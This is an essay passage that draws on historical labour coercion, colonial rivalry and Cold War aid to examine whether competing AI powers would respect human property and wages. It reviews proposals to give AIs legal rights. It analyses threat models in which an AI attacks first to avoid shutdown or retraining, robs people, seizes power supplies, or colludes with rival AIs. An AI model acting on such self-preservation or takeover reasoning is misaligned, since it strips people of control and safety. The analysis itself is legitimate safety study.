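The plague reached England in 1348 and killed between a third and a half of the population. Landowners had as many fields as before but far fewer people to work them, so they had to bid against one another for workers. They tried to stop the bidding by law. The Ordinance of Labourers of 1349 required people to work for the wages customary before the plague, and Parliament reinforced it with the Statute of Labourers in 1351. An employer who paid more could forfeit twice the sum. The employers were the rivals, paying a higher wage was the deviation,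 and the state punished it, so the arrangement was an explicit cartel with the force of law.

Wages rose despite the law. A landowner whose crops were rotting in the field lost more by obeying the law than by breaking it, and he could disguise extra pay as meals or grain, much as Stigler's sellers hid their discounts. Workers who disliked the terms on one manor could leave for another.

Lords in much of eastern Europe later succeeded where the English had failed, and imposed a "second serfdom" on their peasants. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto date it from the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries to the eighteenth, in lands from Mecklenburg and Prussia to Russia and Hungary. Before the plague, lords east of the Elbe had attracted western settlers by offering them full freedom.

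*The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969) explains why a shortage of workers can lead to either freedom or bondage for them. Suppose a peasant needs 40 sacks of grain a year to live. While land is scarce, he can grow 45 on a poor plot of his own. After a plague, good land lies empty and he can grow 90.

| Sacks of grain a year | Land scarce | Land plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| The least a peasant will accept from a lord if he can leave | 45 | 90 |
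| The least a lord must leave him if he can't | 40 | 40 |
| What lords gain per peasant by stopping him from leaving | 5 | 50 |

When land is plentiful, even lords who colluded perfectly would have to leave a free peasant 90 sacks, because he could farm for himself. This option protects him as the power to stay away protects a customer. But the plague has also made it ten times as profitable for the lords to take that option away. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work can't all exist together, though any two can. Which two survive depends on what the government does.

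In Russia the government sided with one group of landowners, the soldiers it paid with estates during its long wars. The estates were worth little without peasants, and many peasants were moving to newly conquered land in the east and south-east. Great magnates lured others away by offering them privileges and protection. The magnates usually won this bidding, so they favored free movement, while the soldiers opposed it. Then Ivan the Terrible and a period of civil war weakened the magnates, whom Domar calls the peasants' "friends", and by the middle of the seventeenth century the peasants were serfs.

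Domar admitted that his model couldn't explain why serfdom failed to return in England after the plague, and he offered a political explanation instead. Estates had probably lost very different shares of their people. Landowners who had lost the most would have welcomed migrating workers, at least for a while, but those who had lost the fewest would have wanted to stop them, so landowners could not press the government together. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) summarizes historians who thought scarcity itself protected peasants, because they could leave for empty farms and town workshops.

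The historian Brenner, in *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* (1976), rejected both accounts and argued that the outcome depended on the balance of power between lords and peasants. Villages in western Germany, for example, had long experience of acting together against their lords, much more than villages in the east. He replied to critics in *The Brenner Debate* (1985) that the same changes in population and trade had produced very different results in different regions.

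Later evidence suggests that Domar and Brenner may each have been partly right. In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie used data from 1757 on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia and found that more land per worker led, on balance, to more coercion. Bohemia's lords already had the power to coerce, and they used it more where they had more to gain. The study compares villages within one serf society, so it can't show why English lords never regained the same power.

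If the pattern carries over, being valuable to AI powers would not be enough to protect people. Each power would have a reason to offer people better terms, but the powers together would have a reason to stop them from leaving.

### Africa in 1885 and Egypt in 1956

European empires competed fiercely in the 1880s, and Africans gained little from it. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments, none of them African, agreed on rules for claiming African territory. A state that took a new stretch of coast had to notify the others and establish real authority there. Most of the borders came from later treaties between pairs of empires, but the conference made disputes easier to settle and helped rivals find out quickly what the others were doing. Sellers also find it easier to collude when they can quickly see what their rivals are doing. By 1914 Ethiopia and Liberia were almost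 the only independent states left on the continent.

The empires were still competing, but to be the first to take the land. African rulers could offer a treaty or trading rights, but an empire that could occupy the territory had little reason to keep paying for them. Ethiopia did better partly because its emperor, Menelik II, obtained rifles from Italy, France and Russia while each was trying to gain influence there. In 1896 he used them to defeat an Italian army at Adwa. Rivalry helped him because he used what he gained from it to make his country harder to conquer.

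In the Cold War, Egypt drew aid from both blocs. In December 1955, a few months after Egypt had bought arms from the Soviet bloc, the United States and Britain offered money for a high dam at Aswan. The Americans withdrew the offer in July 1956, and a week later President Nasser nationalized the Suez Canal. Israel, Britain and France invaded that autumn but left under pressure from both superpowers. In 1958 the Soviet Union agreed to lend money for the dam, and in the following years the United States sold Egypt wheat on easy terms.

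Each superpower wanted Egypt's allegiance and wanted to keep it from the other. Allegiance is harder to seize than a coastline, because it is worth much more when a government gives it willingly. Taking Egypt by force would also have meant confronting the other superpower. When one superpower withdrew an offer, as the Americans did over the Aswan High Dam, Egypt could still turn to the other.

Hungary had no such choice. In the same weeks as the Suez invasion, Soviet troops crushed an uprising there, and the United States did not intervene because in practice it treated Hungary as part of the Soviet sphere. The superpowers had divided Europe as A and B could divide their town, so a country in one half could not seek a better offer from the other superpower. Bidding for allies could also do great damage, as in Angola, where the two blocs armed opposite sides of a civil war.

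AI powers might resemble the empires if they want things they can take, such as land, minerals and power stations, or the superpowers if they want things people have to give, such as trust, legitimacy and willing work. A power that could do without people's cooperation would not need these last three.

### Whether AIs would keep the law toward people

Some writers think people could be safe even if they had nothing to offer. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that people worry too much about whether future robots will share their values. People already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to live in peace with foreigners whose values they dislike. These require only that each side knows what to expect and can translate what the other says. AIs would also need law to deal with one another, and Hanson hopes that the same law would cover people. He compares this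 to choosing a country to retire to, where it matters more whether people respect your property than whether anyone wants to hire you.

Hanson accepts that people might earn little. He notes that when cars replaced horses, most horses could not earn enough to cover their keep. But unlike horses, people can own and save money. At 5% interest, $1,000 grows to about $131,500 in a century. Even if AIs became vastly richer, their wealth would do people little harm except where both wanted the same scarce thing, such as a house by the sea. This assumes that the AIs keep respecting people's savings.

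Katja Grace, an AI researcher, describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack, so that anyone who tries to dominate the weak has to face everyone else. Among AIs too, a conspirator would have to recruit a majority without anyone reporting the plot. Once a majority had robbed one minority, each member of that majority would have more reason to fear being in the next minority robbed. Neither deterrent depends on human kindness. But human compassion may explain some of law's present stability, and Grace isn't sure how much.

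A simple calculation, which is not hers, shows what the second reason requires. Suppose people own a share s of everything, and several equal AI powers own the rest. If the powers rob people, there is a probability q that the law among the powers themselves later breaks down, and the fighting would then destroy a share d of everything. Ignoring the cost of the robbery itself, it pays when

s > q × d.

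If people own 10% of everything and the fighting would destroy half of it, the rivals gain by robbing them unless the chance of a breakdown is above 20%. If people own only 1%, a chance above 2% is enough to protect them. By this calculation, a small human share is safer than a large one.

Yudkowsky and Soares in effect put q close to zero. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they say that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he was likely to rob you. Humans never respected the property of dodos, and until recently they often ignored the property of people from other cultures. The AIs might also be able to verify one another's honesty directly, in which case they would learn nothing new about one another from seeing one of them rob people.

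They add the example of a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require its human residents to obey the mice's decisions. The arrangement would clearly collapse, though nobody can say when. This is a strong objection to any plan in which people keep owning or running most of the world. It is weaker against Hanson's retirees, who might hold only a small share, although a power that could take even a small share without losing anything would still gain by doing so.

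Grace foresaw part of the reply. A majority can more easily agree to rob a minority if an obvious line separates the two, because each robber can then treat the robbery as an exception that threatens nobody on their own side. She suggests blurring the line with many kinds of AI, human-machine mixtures, and plenty of trade and friendship between them. She warns against giving people and AIs separate laws from the start. Hanson likewise advises people to live among the AIs, settle disputes through the same institutions, and keep any formal difference in treatment as small as possible.

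Unlike hens, people would already hold deeds and contracts under the law that AIs came to use. That might make it more awkward to exclude them, but legal rights have not always protected weaker groups. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States and a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in their favor against Georgia. In 1838 the US Army forced most of those who remained in the south-east to leave, and the white settlers who took their land continued to respect one another's titles.

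### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the opposite end. They ask what the law could give AIs that would make peace with people more profitable than war. They have in mind AIs that can make long-term plans, whose goals differ from ours, and that are strong enough to threaten people but not strong enough to win at no cost. Under present law such an AI is its developer's property. The developer has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI, expecting this, has reason to strike first. They represent the choice with these payoffs:

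| | The AI attacks | The AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, the AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, the AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would do better in peace. Threatening the AI with penalties doesn't help, because it already expects the worst. A treaty between the two sides wouldn't help either, because there might be no court left to enforce it after a breach.

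Their solution is to let AIs make small contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, for instance, and a court could enforce the deal. In their example, each side gains 3 from every exchange, and the exchanges can continue indefinitely unless one side attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring.

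Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were necessary. That is true only if the parties are patient enough. If δ is the discount factor from one deal to the next, an endless series of deals worth 3 each has a present value of 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds the attacker's prize of 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, trade is worth at most 3,000 however long it lasts, and attacking is worth more. With interest at 5% a year, the two sides would have to make at least 82 deals a year, so trade would have to bring each side about 5% of the attacker's prize every year.

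In Salib and Goldstein's model, the winner of an attack gets only a fixed prize, because the gains from trade disappear along with the other party. Patience therefore favors peace. When two powers could seize everything from each other, the winner got all the future income, so patience made no difference or made things worse. Salib and Goldstein's model works only if people contribute something that an attacker could not keep.

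Mutual attack is also a stable outcome, because each side should attack if it expects the other to, even when trade would be worth much more to both. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to each side, attacking is the better choice only when the chance of being attacked is above 83%. If trade is worth 5,500, that threshold falls to 33%. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would show AIs that people mean to cooperate.

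They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded for centuries have less religious conflict today. In one experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. One review of research on countries found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. In all these cases, though, both sides could work, buy and fight back on roughly equal terms.

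The rights might make an AI stronger as well as more peaceful, and an AI that grew rich enough could eventually stop needing people. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to them, such as a ban on improving its own abilities without human oversight or on buying weapons. They would not give AIs a right to reproduce or to keep their affairs private. Threats of punishment would work for the first time on an AI with money and contracts, because a court could take them away. They also suggest that people could make an attack more harmful to the AI itself, for instance with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after a takeover. Losing those chips might hurt an AI a great deal and people only a little.

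The scheme fails against an AI that could defeat people with almost no losses and get nothing useful from them. Salib and Goldstein think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful, and would attack whether or not it had the rights.

### What people could sell, and for how long

People could start by selling what they own, such as land, minerals and computers, but they can sell these only once. A reader of the pair's LessWrong post, also called *AI Rights for Human Safety*, asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The answer was that this depends largely on whether people can keep producing something that AIs want.

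People may do some jobs better than AIs for a while. Robots still struggle with some work that needs hands, and AI skills are uneven in ways that are hard to predict. Salib and Goldstein expect these advantages to run out eventually, so their hopes for the longer run rest on comparative advantage. Even someone who is worse at every task can be worth hiring, because that frees the other party for more valuable work.

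An AI can gain by hiring people even if they work much more slowly than it does. Suppose it is short of computer chips, and each chip earns $100 an hour on the work the AI values most. Repairing its own machines would take one hour of a chip's time, while a person could do the same job in five hours. The AI gains by hiring the person at any wage below $20 an hour. If it finds more valuable uses for its chips, so that each chip earns $1,000 an hour, it gains at any wage below $200 an hour.

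But the wage may not be enough to live on. If chips become so plentiful that an extra hour of one is worth only $5, the most the AI will pay is $1 an hour. In the 2025 interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan raised this objection, and Salib agreed that wages could fall below subsistence. Salib also accepted Filan's suggestion that explaining a task to a person might take a very advanced AI more effort than doing it.

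Which resource the AI is short of matters as much as how capable it is. People don't consume chips, so an AI short of chips loses nothing by keeping people alive. But people do need energy. A human body uses about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, not counting homes, farms and transport. If an AI short of electricity had a robot that could do a day's work on less, keeping a person alive would use more energy than having the robot do that person's work. Salib and Goldstein say such an AI would have a strong incentive to take the power supply for itself. They add that a more capable AI might also find new sources of energy, such as fusion, which would remove the conflict.

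Nobody knows how long such trade would last, and Salib acknowledged in the interview that the arrangement depends on that uncertainty. If both sides could foresee the year when people would have nothing left to sell, they would expect a conflict then, and each would have a reason to strike earlier. Similarly, A and B started cutting prices when they knew that the market would close after week 52. Filan pointed out that research into when human work will lose its value could therefore be dangerous if it reached a gloomy answer and the AIs could read it too.

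### Whether rivals would bid for people

Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as a single player. If two AI powers both need repairs done, the five-hour job is worth $100 to each, and competition between them raises the wage towards $20 an hour. If they collude, tacitly or openly, they need only match what people could earn without them. Salib and Goldstein expect people to go on working for one another even when AIs are better at everything, because AIs would be too expensive to hire for many jobs. If people could make $6 an hour that way, the powers could not push their wages below $6, which is the same protection that empty farmland gave English peasants.

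The lowest wage depends on people keeping enough land, energy and tools to live without the powers. If the powers owned all of these, it would fall to whatever keeps a worker alive, as it did for serfs. People would be worse off than under any collusion between A and B, even if every contract were voluntary and every court were fair. Hanson's advice to hold on to property therefore matters to workers as well as retirees.

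Two or more powers could also protect people in a way that one could not. An attack by one power would destroy its rivals' workers and trading partners, so the rivals would have reasons to resist it. The Russian magnates had a similar reason to protect peasants' freedom to leave other people's estates, and their support lasted only as long as they gained from free movement and had the power to defend it.
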